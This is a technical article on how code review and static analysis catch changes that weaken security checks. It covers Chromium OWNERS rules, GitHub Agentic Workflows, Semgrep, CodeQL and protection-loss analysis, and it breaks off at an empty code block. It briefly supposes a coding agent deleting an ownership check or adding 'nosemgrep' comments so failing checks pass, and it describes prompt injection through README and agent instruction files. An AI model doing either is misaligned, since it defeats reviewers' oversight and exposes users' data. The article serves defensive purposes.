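Chromium has used path rules for security review on a very large code base, and its rules are more precise than a list of folders. The browser runs the code that displays web pages in restricted processes called sandboxes. Those processes must message a more powerful process to do things such as saving a file. If the powerful process accepts a message it should reject, an attacker who has taken over a web page's process can use that message to escape the sandbox.

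Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires each change to have a positive review from an owner of every folder it touches. Owners are listed in files called OWNERS, which by default also cover subfolders. An owner of a parent folder can therefore approve a sensitive change further down without the security team seeing it. This differs from the risk on GitHub, where a general rule can remove the security team from a file's required reviewers.

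The OWNERS file for one group of shared browser code deals with this in two lines:

```
per-file *.mojom=set noparent
per-file *.mojom=file://ipc/SECURITY_OWNERS
```

Files ending in `.mojom` define messages in Mojo, Chromium's system for communication between processes. The first line stops owners of parent folders from approving changes to these files, and the second gives that power to a list of security reviewers. According to a comment in the Chromium file, the purpose is to avoid introducing new sandbox escapes. Similar pairs of lines cover an older message format and the code that converts data for sending. The rules are looser for neighbouring lists of settings names and web addresses, where the same OWNERS file lets any established contributor approve changes.

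According to Chromium's *IPC Reviews*, the reviewers on the list assume that an attacker fully controls the less trusted process and look for ways the attacker could exploit the message. This is separate from the security review of a new feature's overall design. Chromium's *SECURITY_OWNERS* also makes the same group responsible for the code that implements shared memory, another way for processes to exchange data.

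Chromium allows `set noparent` only with owner lists that the project has approved centrally, because any team could otherwise stop everyone else from approving changes to its folder. The file that records these lists has 11 entries under security reviews, including those for the Linux, Mac and Windows sandboxes.

As an exception, a bot called Rubber Stamper can review changes that are easy to verify, such as a clean revert, which undoes an earlier change. The project doesn't let the bot give an owner's approval, because then anyone able to create a revert could undo a security fix with no other person involved.

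Release managers, the engineers on duty to keep the build working, and a few other groups can also bypass the ownership rules by setting a label. Written policy restricts what each group may use the label for, so this restriction depends on people following the policy. When a security owner writes the change, a review from any suitable contributor is enough, so a second security specialist may never read it.

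### Content patterns in Linux

Unlike CODEOWNERS, the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file can match words in a patch as well as file paths. In an example from a Linux kernel commit, a patch to a README for input devices deletes the word "clang", the name of a compiler. The *get_maintainer* script lists the maintainers of input devices because of the path, and the compiler's maintainers because of the word. It also prints the pattern that matched, so people can see why they received the patch.

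A content rule matches even when its pattern appears only on a deleted line, which is what a security team needs to catch removed protections. A rule for `owner_id` would catch the deleted ownership check in the invoice endpoint, whichever file it was in. Ownership rules on GitHub and GitLab match only paths, so a team there has to write its own check to do the same.

The kernel's script lists the people to whom contributors should email their patches, but it doesn't block anything. According to the Linux kernel instructions, when a file matches only a loose file-name pattern, the script also adds people who have signed off on earlier changes to that file. This gives some protection against an entry that names the wrong maintainer.

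| System | What a rule matches | When several rules match | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub CODEOWNERS | Path | The last one wins | GitHub blocks the merge if a branch rule requires owners' approval |
| GitHub required reviewer rule | Path | Every team's requirement applies | GitHub blocks the merge |
| GitLab CODEOWNERS | Path | The last one in each section wins, and every section applies | GitLab blocks the merge if the branch setting is on, except for optional sections |
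| Chromium OWNERS | Folder and file name | Parent folders' owners can also approve, unless `set noparent` applies | The change can't go in without an override |
| Linux MAINTAINERS | Path and content | The script lists everyone who matches | The script doesn't block anything |

### Protected files in GitHub Agentic Workflows

All these rules act on a change that somebody has already submitted. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as part of a repository's automation, can apply a path rule before a pull request exists. The agent records its proposed changes, and a separate job with its own permissions turns them into a patch, checks it and opens the pull request.

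GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists the files that the job protects by default:

- package manifests and lockfiles, such as `package.json`, `go.mod` and `requirements.txt`, which determine what outside code the program uses;
- the `.github/` folder, folders of scripts that Git runs automatically, and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot;
- CODEOWNERS, wherever it is in the repository;
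- instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`;
- common documents such as `README.md` and `SECURITY.md`.

GitHub includes the documents because agents often read them for background. It is guarding against mistakes by the agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An agent that could rewrite the README could pass such instructions to the next agent.

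The `protected-files` setting controls what happens when a patch touches one of these files. With `blocked`, the job fails. With `fallback-to-issue`, the job opens an issue instead of pushing the change. The issue contains a warning and instructions for a person to apply or reject the patch. With `allowed`, the change goes through like any other. A team can also exempt particular files, for example to let an agent maintain the changelog.

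In late May 2026, GitHub's documentation still gave `blocked` as the default, but the project was correcting that entry the same month. A team that wants a hard stop should set `blocked` explicitly in its workflow. If a workflow takes the policy from a variable and the value isn't one of the three policy values, the job treats it as `blocked`. A typo therefore stops the change, which is safer than how GitHub handles a bad line in CODEOWNERS.

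The default list protects files that support the program but leaves most of the program's own code unprotected. Neither `auth/session.py` nor `billing/invoices.py` is on it, so the agent could still delete the ownership check. The `allowed-files` setting can close this gap by rejecting patches that touch anything outside the listed paths, such as `docs/**`. The `excluded-files` setting removes matching files from the patch before the job checks it. Using it for `auth/**` would keep the agent's edits to the login code out of the pull request, but the rest of the change might depend on those edits and fail without them.

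By default, the system also opens pull requests as drafts, so GitHub doesn't ask code owners to review them until someone marks them as ready. These pull requests don't start the repository's automatic checks unless the team configures them to. If a team's flags come from those checks, an agent's pull request could have no flag simply because the checks never ran.

### How open-source projects use CODEOWNERS

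Few popular projects use CODEOWNERS files. In *Automated Code Review Assignments*, Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) examined the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, using data up to October 2024. Only 675 (6.75%) had a CODEOWNERS file, and 30 of those files had syntax or path errors. The other 645 had a median of two rules, but a few very long files raised the average to about 40.

In 244 of the 645 files, the only rule was `*`, which assigns every file in the repository to the same owners and so can't pick out sensitive changes. The most common narrower patterns covered the `.github/` folder and documentation. No login or permission folder was among the common patterns, but projects name such folders in many different ways, so this is weak evidence of how many projects protect them.

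The researchers also measured how often a named owner took part in a pull request. Their results depend heavily on which pull requests they counted:

| What an owner did | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, approved or merged | 42% | 81 repositories where the rules covered at least 90% of files, with one recent pull request touching an owned file from each |
| Reviewed, approved or merged | 38% | 81 repositories where the rules covered at most 10% of files, sampled in the same way |
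| Reviewed, approved or merged | 19% | All pull requests collected from 222 repositories |
| Reviewed | 24–26% | Pull requests that changed an owned file, after the repository adopted CODEOWNERS |
| Approved | 41% in the median repository | Pull requests with a named individual owner, in 120 repositories that had at least ten of these |

The 19% figure is the least useful because it includes pull requests that touched no owned files. The 24–26% range is better but still too low. Two-thirds of the relevant pull requests touched only team-owned files, and GitHub hides the membership of many teams, so the study had to record these pull requests as having no owner involved, even if a team member had reviewed them. The 41% median largely avoids this problem because it counts only cases with a named person. By that measure, owners approved fewer than half of the changes in a typical repository.

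These rates don't measure how well a merge gate works, because Lulla and colleagues couldn't tell whether an owner's approval had been compulsory. Only administrators can see a repository's older branch protection settings, and the newer rulesets show only their current state. In 15 of the 120 repositories, an owner had approved at least 90% of the relevant pull requests. Those repositories may be the ones that enforce the rule, but nobody outside the projects can check. The study does suggest that people asked to review a change often don't respond when their approval isn't required.

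Adopting a CODEOWNERS file changed who did the reviewing. In 139 repositories that named individual owners, those owners' share of human review activity rose from 20% to 25% in the year after adoption. Review activity per pull request rose by only 2%, so the file seems to have shifted existing review work to the named owners without adding much. A company that sends more changes to its security team should expect a similar shift and will need to make time for the team's extra reviews.

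Owner lists also contain people who have left or moved to other work. Lulla and colleagues looked at ten owners outside their project's hundred most frequent committers and found that three had made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed nothing between 2022 and 2024. Chromium expects owners to have written or reviewed substantial work in the folder within the last ninety days, and regularly removes inactive ones. Without such a policy, a team's code changes may require approval from someone who no longer works there.

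### What a path leaves out

Even with the right owners and a working gate, a path only shows where a change is. Suppose `billing/invoices.py` changes fifty times a year and two of those changes weaken a protection. A rule that requires security review for the file flags all fifty, with perfect recall for that file but 4% precision. The security team gets the same request for a new currency field as for a deleted ownership check. If a pull request changes forty files, the reviewer must also work out which ones matter.

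New files cause the opposite problem. If the agent puts the PDF endpoint in `billing/pdf.py`, the repaired CODEOWNERS file sends it to the Python team, because nobody has written a rule for the new file. A rule for the whole `/billing/` folder would catch it, but it would also catch every other billing change.

A team can instead make the security team the owner of `*` and add later lines that assign known harmless paths to other people. A new file in an unlisted folder then gets a security review until someone decides it doesn't need one. This works better for a small payment service than for a large application where people create files all day.

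A path rule can also stop covering code when the code moves, as happened when the login code left `auth/`. If a developer moves only the ownership check from `billing/invoices.py` to `shared/access.py`, the security team still sees that pull request because it changes the old file. Whoever reviews the move is probably the last person with an obvious reason to notice that the new file has no rule, and should ask for one in the same pull request.

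Chromium reduces these problems by putting message definitions in `.mojom` files, so a pattern for that ending also matches new ones. A web team could similarly require permission checks to go in files ending in `_access.py`. The pattern `*_access.py` would then cover new files in any folder, provided that authors follow the convention and no later line overrides it.

But the endpoints that use those checks would still be in ordinary files. Suppose `get_invoice` calls `load_invoice_for`, which checks who owns the invoice, and an agent replaces that call with `db.get_invoice_or_404`, which doesn't. The protected file hasn't changed, so its owners aren't asked to review the change. To catch this, a program has to determine from the code which function the endpoint now calls.

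## Static analysis limited to the change

Static analysis can detect an agent's switch from `load_invoice_for` to `db.get_invoice_or_404` because it examines the code, not only the file's path. Two widely used tools, Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL, match patterns against the structure of the code and trace how data moves through it.

### Matching patterns on the syntax tree

A text search for `db.get_invoice_or_404` would find the agent's new call, but also every comment that mentions the function. An analyser avoids this by first parsing the file into a syntax tree, in which each node is a piece of the program, such as a function, a call or an argument. Comments and line breaks don't affect the tree. A rule describes a small pattern of nodes, and the analyser reports a finding (GitHub calls it an alert) wherever part of the tree matches that pattern.

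Semgrep's patterns look like ordinary code. This rule bans direct calls to the database function everywhere except inside `load_invoice_for`:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-read-without-owner-check
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Use load_invoice_for, which checks the owner.
    patterns:
      - pattern: db.get_invoice_or_404(...)
      - pattern-not-inside: |
          def load_invoice_for(...):
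              ...
```

The three dots stand for any arguments or any statements. According to Semgrep's *Rule syntax*, the tool first collects the matches for the positive patterns and then uses the negative ones to discard some of them. Here it finds every call and discards the one inside `load_invoice_for`. A pattern can also contain metavariables such as `$F`, which can stand for any piece of code but must stand for the same piece throughout. A rule that finds files a program opens and never closes needs a metavariable, so that closing a different file doesn't count as closing the first.

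### Tracing data from input to a dangerous operation

A change can be unsafe even when no single line looks wrong. If `db.get_invoice_or_404` inserts its argument directly into a database command, only `parse_invoice_id` stops an attacker from putting commands into the web address. Whether the database call is safe therefore depends on where its argument came from.

Taint analysis works this out in four steps:

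1. The tool marks every value from a source, a place where untrusted data enters, as tainted. Here the source is `invoice_id`.
2. It follows the taint through assignments, operators and function calls.
3. It clears the taint when the value passes through a sanitizer, code that makes the data safe. Here that is `parse_invoice_id`.
4. It reports a finding if a tainted value reaches a sink, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data. Here that is the database call.

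Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* explains that a team can define all of these with ordinary Semgrep patterns. The rule finds nothing in the current endpoint. If someone changes the validation line to `number = invoice_id`, the taint reaches the database and Semgrep reports it.

CodeQL first turns the program into a database that queries can search. To trace data, it builds a graph whose nodes are expressions that hold a value at run time, and whose edges show where each value can go. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes ordinary data flow from taint tracking. After `y = x + 1`, ordinary data flow doesn't follow `x` into `y`, because the value has changed. Taint tracking does, because anyone who controls `x` also influences `y`. CodeQL can trace within one function, which is fast, or through the whole program, which takes more time and memory. Like call graphs, these graphs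 can miss connections, such as when a library's source code isn't available.

Semgrep's free edition traces data within one function at a time. The paid product also follows data between functions and, if the team turns this on, between files. But according to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*, pull request scans don't include cross-file analysis. If one file passes an unsanitized invoice number to a database call in another, the team may not find out until a full scan after the merge.

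### Reporting only what is new

An old code base can have hundreds of findings, and few people would read them all on every pull request. Semgrep's *How to trigger diff-aware scans using environment variables* describes differential scanning, in which the tool scans the code before and after a change and reports only the findings that the change introduced.

To do this, it must recognise an old finding in the new version. Each finding gets a fingerprint, because line numbers change whenever someone adds code above them, such as a new import at the top of the file. Semgrep's *Remove duplicate findings* describes a fingerprint made from the file path, the rule's name, and the rule's pattern with the matched code filled in. Semgrep hashes these together and appends an index to distinguish identical matches in the same file. Adding an unrelated line in the middle of a match doesn't change the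 fingerprint.

Renaming a file changes the fingerprints of its findings. GitHub also matches alerts by fingerprint, and its *SARIF support for code scanning* warns that when a file's path changes, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one. Semgrep rules that match a whole function cause a similar problem, because after any edit to the function, a finding that somebody has already dealt with comes back as new. Rule authors can avoid this by pointing the finding at one small expression inside the function.

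GitHub also filters CodeQL's alerts by line. Until 2023, a pull request showed every alert unique to its branch. GitHub's *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023) announced that only alerts inside changed lines would appear. GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025) describes moving this filter into the scan itself to save time.

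GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* describes the filter in detail for teams that run CodeQL on their own servers. The team lists the ranges of lines that the pull request added or modified, using the new file's line numbers. It then keeps only the alerts with a main or related location that overlaps one of these ranges. A block of the diff that only deletes lines produces no range.

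This filter can hide a flaw that the pull request created. In the earlier example, the pull request changed a line to `number = invoice_id`. A CodeQL query for this flaw would normally put its alert on the next line, where the number reaches the database, and link to the function's parameter, where the number came in. The pull request changed neither of those lines, and the filter doesn't examine the step between them, so the alert doesn't appear on the pull request. Semgrep would report the flaw because the finding appears only in the second scan.

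GitLab's design for diff-based scanning analyses the modified files and the files that depend on them, up to a preset depth. This can catch problems that a change causes in dependent files, without requiring a full scan.

### Why deleting a check raises no alert

Now run both techniques on the agent's original diff, which deletes the two-line ownership check from the invoice endpoint.

Most pattern rules look for bad code that is present, such as a call to `eval` or a setting that turns off a safeguard. The diff adds no code, so they have nothing new to match. Taint analysis finds nothing either, since `parse_invoice_id` still cleans the invoice number. The check is an `if` statement, which has no node in CodeQL's data-flow graph because it carries no value. The invoice takes the same path from the database to `jsonify` with or without the check. A query author can make CodeQL treat a particular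 comparison as a barrier, but only after deciding that the comparison matters.

Both scans therefore give the same findings, and the differential report is empty.

Deleting a check raises an alert only if a rule requires that check. Even then, GitHub's filter drops the alert if the diff only deletes lines, because there are no changed lines for the alert to fall in. GitHub applies a similar condition to results that other tools upload, showing an alert in the pull request's check only if it is on lines that the author added or edited. A team that wants to catch deletions should have the analyser's own job pass or fail the pull request, using a before-and-after comparison, rather than depend on GitHub's display of the results.

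### Two rules for a missing check

A rule can look for a protection more easily if the protection has a name. Suppose the team moves the two-line comparison into a function, `require_owner(user, invoice)`, and each endpoint calls it after loading an invoice. The team could then write a rule on deleted lines:

```text
for each line that the diff deletes:
    if the line contains "require_owner", "owner_id",
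       "require_login", "parse_invoice_id" or "audit_log":
        flag the pull request
```

Or it could write a rule about what every endpoint must contain:

```text
for each request handler in the proposed version:
    if the handler calls db.get_invoice_or_404
       and does not call require_owner after that:
        flag the handler
```

The deletion rule needs only the diff and a short script, but the must-call rule needs an analyser. Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax examples* includes two must-call rules, one that finds web routes without an authentication decorator and one that finds code that calls `make_transaction` without first calling `verify_transaction`. Rule writers often get such rules wrong by excluding the safe case with `pattern-not`, which compares pieces of code of the same size. The safe case is a longer stretch of code that contains the risky call, so Semgrep recommends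 `pattern-not-inside`.

The two rules catch different changes:

| Change | Deleted lines | Must call |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `require_owner` from the invoice endpoint | Flagged | Flagged |
| Add the PDF endpoint with no ownership check | Missed | Flagged |
| Delete the comparison inside `require_owner` | Flagged | Missed |
| Move the `require_owner` call below the `return` | Flagged | Missed |
| Return the invoice early, above the check, for "preview" requests | Missed | Missed |
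| Remove an old endpoint completely (harmless) | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Add a page that shows every visitor one sample invoice (harmless) | Not flagged | Flagged |

Together they catch four of the five harmful changes. Both miss the early return because the diff only adds lines and the endpoint still contains the call to the check. To catch it, a stricter rule must require the check on every path through the function from the database call to a `return`.

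If the deletion rule ignored any line that the diff also adds back elsewhere, it would raise many fewer false positives on code cleanup, but it would also miss the check that moved below the `return` and the reordered middleware that trusted forged headers.

A more precise version of the deletion rule uses the analyser to look for security checks instead of flaws. The team writes a pattern for the check, `require_owner(...)`, runs it on both versions of the code and flags any match that disappears. Unlike a text search, this ignores comments and reformatting. But it needs its own comparison script, because an ordinary scan counts a missing match as a resolved problem. Semgrep's *Findings in CI* lists "fixed" as the status for a finding that disappears because the code changed.

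When a team first turns on the must-call rule, a differential scan leaves out old endpoints that lack the check because they are already in the base branch. This keeps the number of initial findings manageable, but the old endpoints stay vulnerable unless somebody also runs one full scan and works through the results.

Semgrep also lets a developer silence a finding by putting a `nosemgrep` comment on the line. An agent could do the same to make a failing check pass, so a pull request that adds one of these comments should get its own flag.

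### A rule for each kind of protection

These four rules would work for the invoice application. Each has at least one harmless change that sets it off.

| Protection | Rule | Harmless change that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Flag any request handler that doesn't call `require_login` and isn't on a list of public pages | A new status page that returns only "ok" |
| Permissions | Flag any function that calls `db.get_invoice_or_404` without calling `require_owner` afterwards | A nightly job that reads invoices to send payment reminders, with no user involved |
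| Validation | Flag any route from a web address or form to a database call that doesn't pass through a `parse_` function | Replacing `parse_invoice_id` with the framework's own integer check in the route |
| Logging | Flag any deleted line that contains `audit_log.write` | Splitting a long logging call over two lines |

The first two are must-call rules, the third uses taint analysis, and the last checks deleted lines. A deletion rule suits logging because the company probably doesn't want an audit record for every page, so requiring one everywhere would flag a lot of ordinary code. But the deletion rule misses new endpoints that have no logging. A team could add a must-call rule for the few functions that return personal data.

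Most of these false positives are easy to fix, for example by adding the status page to the list of public pages. Teams need to make these fixes because developers stop reading warnings from a tool that is usually wrong. The list then belongs in the security-sensitive region, because adding an endpoint to it exempts that endpoint from the login rule.

According to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*, the results check fails by default only for problems with a severity of error, high or critical. If a team labels its new permission rule a "warning", the rule's alerts will appear but the check will still pass.

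### How analysers did on commits that introduced vulnerabilities

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested analysers on real commits that had introduced vulnerabilities. They started from an existing dataset, in which an algorithm had traced the lines changed by each security fix back to the commits that contributed to the flaw. They kept the C and C++ commits they could still compile, leaving 815 commits from 92 projects that had contributed to 319 known vulnerabilities. They counted a function as vulnerable if both the contributing commit and the later fix had changed it.

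They then ran five free tools (Cppcheck, CodeChecker, CodeQL, Flawfinder and Infer) and looked for warnings in the vulnerable functions:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Commits where Flawfinder, the best single tool, gave any warning in a vulnerable function | 52% |
| Commits where CodeQL did | 46% |
| Commits where CodeQL gave a warning of the right general type | 11% |
| Commits where at least one of the five tools gave any warning | 78% |
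| Commits where none did | 22% |
| Sampled warnings that had nothing to do with the vulnerability | 76% |
| Sampled warnings that identified both the right line and the right problem | 7% |

The 78% and 22% add up to the 697 commits in which the researchers could locate a vulnerable function, and not to all 815.

The detection rates are generous because they count any warning in the vulnerable function, even one unrelated to the vulnerability. A hand-checked sample of 400 warnings from vulnerable functions suggests that most were unrelated. The sample excludes warnings in harmless functions, which a reviewer would also have had to read. The study also included warnings that were already there before the commit, so a differential scan would probably have shown fewer warnings in both vulnerable and harmless functions.

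The results are worst for the flaws that matter most here. Of the 38 commits with access control flaws, only one got a warning of the matching type, from CodeQL. None of the 13 commits with a failed protection mechanism got a matching warning. In one of those, the program checked web servers' certificates through Windows functions, but some of CodeQL's queries for this problem looked for OpenSSL functions.

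Warnings still helped a little in deciding what to read first. Ranking changed functions by CodeQL warnings per line of code reduced the amount a reviewer had to read before reaching the first vulnerable function by 13%. CodeQL scans were also fairly quick, averaging just under six minutes, though Cppcheck scans averaged 45.

This is now a historical baseline, since the tools date from 2023. Two-thirds of the commits also mishandled resources such as memory, which is a much smaller problem in a Python web application. But newer work gives little reason to think that stock rules have improved much since. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 review of 246 security analysers, found that most cover few kinds of weakness and that attackers could rarely exploit what the tools find. It also criticises the sets of test programs as too small, so published detection rates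 for any of these tools deserve some suspicion.

### Checkers written by language models

If stock rules don't cover a team's own code, the team needs to write its own rules. A simple rule takes an estimated five to fifteen minutes to write, according to Semgrep's documentation. Tracing data through a large program takes a much more elaborate query, and few developers know CodeQL's query language. Language models can now do much of the work of writing these rules and queries.

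*QLCoder* (2025) is an agent that reads the public description of a known vulnerability and writes a CodeQL query to detect it. It can look up CodeQL syntax and search existing queries. Its queries had an F1 score of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score requires both high precision and high recall. CodeQL's own queries scored 0.073. IRIS, an earlier system in which a model only supplies CodeQL with likely sources and sinks, scored 0.048.

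The comparison favors QLCoder, because it wrote each query from a description of the flaw, while the stock queries have to work on any program. The result shows that a model can often turn a known flaw into a working rule, which is what a team wants after an incident, but it doesn't show that the agent finds unknown vulnerabilities ten times better. The test included 65 vulnerabilities reported in 2025, to reduce the chance that the model had seen them in training. Models have improved a good deal since, so 0.7 is probably low for a current one.

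KNighter had a model write complete checkers, so the model could make mistakes in the analysis as well as in the rule. *TyPatch* (2026), which builds on KNighter and looks for bugs in operating system kernels, reduces this risk by having the model write only the rule. Given a patch that fixed a bug, the model describes which object to track, which events change the object's state, and which events are violations. One shared analyser does the rest, so a model's error can affect a rule but not the analyser.

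The same form would suit the invoice application, although the kernel study didn't try anything like it:

```text
track:      an invoice
starts as:  "unchecked", when db.get_invoice_or_404 returns it
becomes:    "checked", when require_owner receives it
violation:  a handler returns data from an "unchecked" invoice
```

If the analyser follows each path through the function separately, this rule catches the PDF endpoint, the check below the `return` and the early return for previews. It misses a deletion inside `require_owner`, because the call to that function doesn't change. A model can derive the rule from a past fix, but if the company has never had a leak of this kind, someone has to specify that invoices have owners.

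A generated rule can run without errors and still be wrong. Research on this problem is recent. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (2026) refines vulnerability checkers with evidence from program analysis, and *CheckerBench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that write checkers over long tasks. For everyday use, the security firm Trail of Bits publishes *Semgrep rule creator*, a set of instructions for agents that write Semgrep rules. The instructions are to test safe code as well as dangerous code, include different coding styles, and inspect the syntax tree instead of guessing how Semgrep will parse the code.

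Five tests are a reasonable minimum for the ownership rule. The rule should report nothing on the current endpoint, and nothing after a developer renames a variable in it. It should report the deleted check, the PDF endpoint and the early return. The rule's reviewer should write at least some of these tests, because an agent that misunderstands the requirement will tend to make the same mistake in both the rule and its tests.

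## Comparing the protection before and after a change

A before-and-after comparison works out which protections hold in the base branch and in the proposed version, and flags the pull request if the change removes one. The wording of the diff matters much less than it does for a rule about the text or structure of code, where the rule writer has to anticipate how a check might go missing. The comparison is approximate for ordinary program code but exact for permission rules written in certain small languages.

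### A check on every path

Suppose only administrators may delete invoices, and they can do so from the website or through an interface for other programs (an API):

```python
@app.post("/invoices/<invoice_id>/delete")
def delete_from_website(invoice_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    require_admin(user)
    delete_invoice(parse_invoice_id(invoice_id))
    return "", 204

@app.post("/api/invoices/<invoice_id>/delete")
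def delete_from_api(invoice_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    require_admin(user)
    delete_invoice(parse_invoice_id(invoice_id))
    return "", 204

def delete_invoice(number):
    db.delete("invoices", number)
```

`require_admin` returns a 403 to anyone who isn't an administrator. A pull request then removes it from one route:

```diff
 def delete_from_api(invoice_id):
     user = require_login(request)
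-    require_admin(user)
     delete_invoice(parse_invoice_id(invoice_id))
```

Any customer with a login can now delete any invoice through the API, even though the function that deletes invoices hasn't changed and the website still checks that the user is an administrator.

*Computing counter-examples for privilege protection losses using security models* (Laverdière and Merlo, 2017) defines a loss of protection exactly. A statement is definitely protected by a privilege if the program verifies that privilege on every path that leads to the statement. A loss occurs when a statement appears in both versions of a program and is definitely protected in the old one but not in the new one. A gain is the reverse.

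Before the diff, both paths to `db.delete` pass through `require_admin`, so the statement is definitely protected. After the diff, the path from the API is unchecked, so the change is a loss of protection.

The definition gives different answers from a rule that flags deleted lines containing `require_admin`:

| Change | Deleted-lines rule | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `require_admin` from the API route | Flagged | Loss |
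| Add a third route that calls `delete_invoice` with no check | Missed | Loss |
| Add a branch above the check that deletes at once for "test" requests | Missed | Loss |
| Move the check from both routes into `delete_invoice`, above `db.delete` (harmless) | Flagged | No loss |
| Delete the comparison inside `require_admin` | Missed | Missed |

The comparison is most useful for the third route, where the diff only adds lines but opens an unchecked path to an existing statement. The old version contains that statement too, so it can still serve as the standard. Like a must-call rule, the comparison misses a deletion inside `require_admin`, because the call is still there.

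It also misses the PDF endpoint, which has no old version to compare with. The database read it shares with the original endpoint doesn't help, because the ownership check comes after that read and so never protected it.

### How an analyser follows the paths

The analysis behind this work is called Pattern Traversal Flow Analysis. In simplified form, it goes through these steps for each privilege:

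1. Build a control flow graph of the whole program, with a node for each statement and an edge to every statement that could run next, including statements inside called functions.
2. Start at the program's entry point with the mark "unchecked".
3. Follow every edge. Passing a successful `require_admin` changes the mark to "checked".
4. Record each combination of statement and mark that the search reaches. If it can reach `db.delete` while still "unchecked", the statement isn't definitely protected.
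5. Repeat this for the other version and compare the statements that the two versions share.

The search always finishes, because a program has a finite number of statements and each has only a few possible marks. The real tool uses up to four states for each statement and privilege, since it records separately whether the current function has made the check and whether its caller had already made it.

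A reviewer told only that `db.delete` has lost its protection would be puzzled, because that line isn't in the diff. Laverdière and Merlo therefore also compute a counterexample, an unchecked path from the start of the program to the affected statement. *Detection of protection-impacting changes during software evolution* (Laverdière and Merlo, 2018) then identifies which changed lines are responsible. When protection is lost, these are deleted lines on the old checked paths and added lines on the new unchecked ones. In the example, the tool would point to the deleted call to `require_admin`.

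Once a tool has identified the responsible lines, it can try to revert the changes to them. In a thesis from the same university, Julien (2019) partly reverses the suspect changes to restore the protection, and tests this on 148 pairs of versions of two PHP applications.

### Protection changes in WordPress and MediaWiki

*Just-in-time Detection of Protection-Impacting Changes on WordPress and MediaWiki* (Barrak, Laverdière and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of the method here. WordPress, which is software for running websites, and MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, are both written mainly in PHP and control access through roles and privileges. The study compared 211 pairs of WordPress releases and 193 pairs of MediaWiki releases, then traced the lines responsible for changes in protection to the commits that had added or deleted them.

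| | WordPress | MediaWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with a protection change | 123 of 211 (58%) | 149 of 193 (77%) |
| Commits that altered some protection | 15,700 of 25,069 (62%) | 21,335 of 35,864 (59%) |
| Average analysis time per release pair | About 10 minutes | About 17 minutes |

Barrak and colleagues count gains in protection along with losses, so the 60% of commits includes some that improve security, such as by adding a missing check. Many of the losses will also have been deliberate, as when a site decides to let editors do something that only administrators could do before. A commit counts if just one of its lines lies on a relevant path, so one lost check can lead to several commits being counted.

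Counting lines gives a much smaller share. Laverdière and Merlo found that 10.89% of changed lines across 210 pairs of WordPress releases affected a protection. Among the release pairs with any effect, the median was 47 affected lines. A reviewer could read that many in a few minutes, so a list of lines is more useful than a list of commits. They found effects in 41% of release pairs, against 58% in the later study of almost the same number of pairs, so the two analyses must differ in more than the releases they cover.

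The analyser also introduces errors into the figures. PHP programs can choose which function to call or which file to load while running, so the tool has to assume more paths than really exist. An earlier evaluation put the rate of spurious paths at about 11%, plus or minus three percentage points. The researchers had no list of known vulnerabilities to compare with, so they couldn't determine how many of the losses an attacker could have exploited.

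The comparison may also miss a check that disappears when a file is renamed. The study compared files with GNU Diff, which treats a renamed file as one deletion and one addition, so the statements in the new file have no counterpart in the old one. A team that builds such a tool should match renamed files before comparing them.

### Faster models and flagging everything

Barrak and colleagues thought that 10 to 17 minutes per commit was too long for a project that might receive hundreds of commits a day, so they trained statistical models to predict from quick measurements whether a commit would alter a protection. The 16 measurements included the size of the commit, the length of its message, the author's number of earlier commits, the day of the week and the complexity of the files, but none involved examining permission checks.

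The paper's headline figures are a precision of up to 73.8% and a recall of up to 98.8% for WordPress (98.3% in its table of results), and up to 77.2% and 97.8% for MediaWiki. Precision is the share of flagged commits that altered a protection in either direction. In both projects, the best precision came from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the best recall came from Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each measurement as separate evidence, so no single model achieved both figures. Barrak (2018), a master's thesis with the same title, gives both precision and recall for the random forest.

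The natural comparison is with a "model" that flags every commit. Its recall is 100%, and its precision is simply the share of commits that alter a protection:

| Method | WordPress precision | WordPress recall | MediaWiki precision | MediaWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every commit | 62.6% | 100% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 62.6% | 98.3% | 61.7% | 97.8% |
| Logistic regression | 64.8% | 94.1% | 73.7% | 88.3% |
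| Random forest | 73.8% | 87.6% | 77.2% | 96.0% |

On WordPress, Naive Bayes does no better than flagging everything, since it reaches its high recall by flagging about 98% of commits. The random forest learns something, but these rates imply that it flags about three-quarters of the commits in each project. Roughly 30% of the WordPress commits it would let a reviewer skip did alter a protection, compared with about 9% for MediaWiki.

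A fourth model in the paper, a single decision tree, has identical precision and recall for both projects, which looks like a copying error. Barrak and colleagues also report more missed commits than false positives for the random forest, which is impossible when recall is higher than precision, so they probably swapped the two labels. They also split the commits into training and test sets at random, so a model could learn from later commits and predict earlier ones, which a real team can't do.

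I expect most teams today would be better off running the full analysis. Ten minutes is a long time for a developer to wait to save a commit, but a pull request often waits hours for a reviewer anyway. A team can also store the result for the base branch and analyse only the proposed version.

### The formula for new access

Many organisations keep permission rules outside the program, in policy files that state who may do what to which resource. A pull request can change these files like any others. Because a policy gives a yes or no for every request, comparing two versions comes down to one question:

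```text
New access exists if there is some request r for which
    New(r) is true  and  Old(r) is false
```

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how this works. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its basic rules: Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule allows, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The original ownership check for invoices would look like this, where `principal` is the caller and `resource` is the invoice:

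```text
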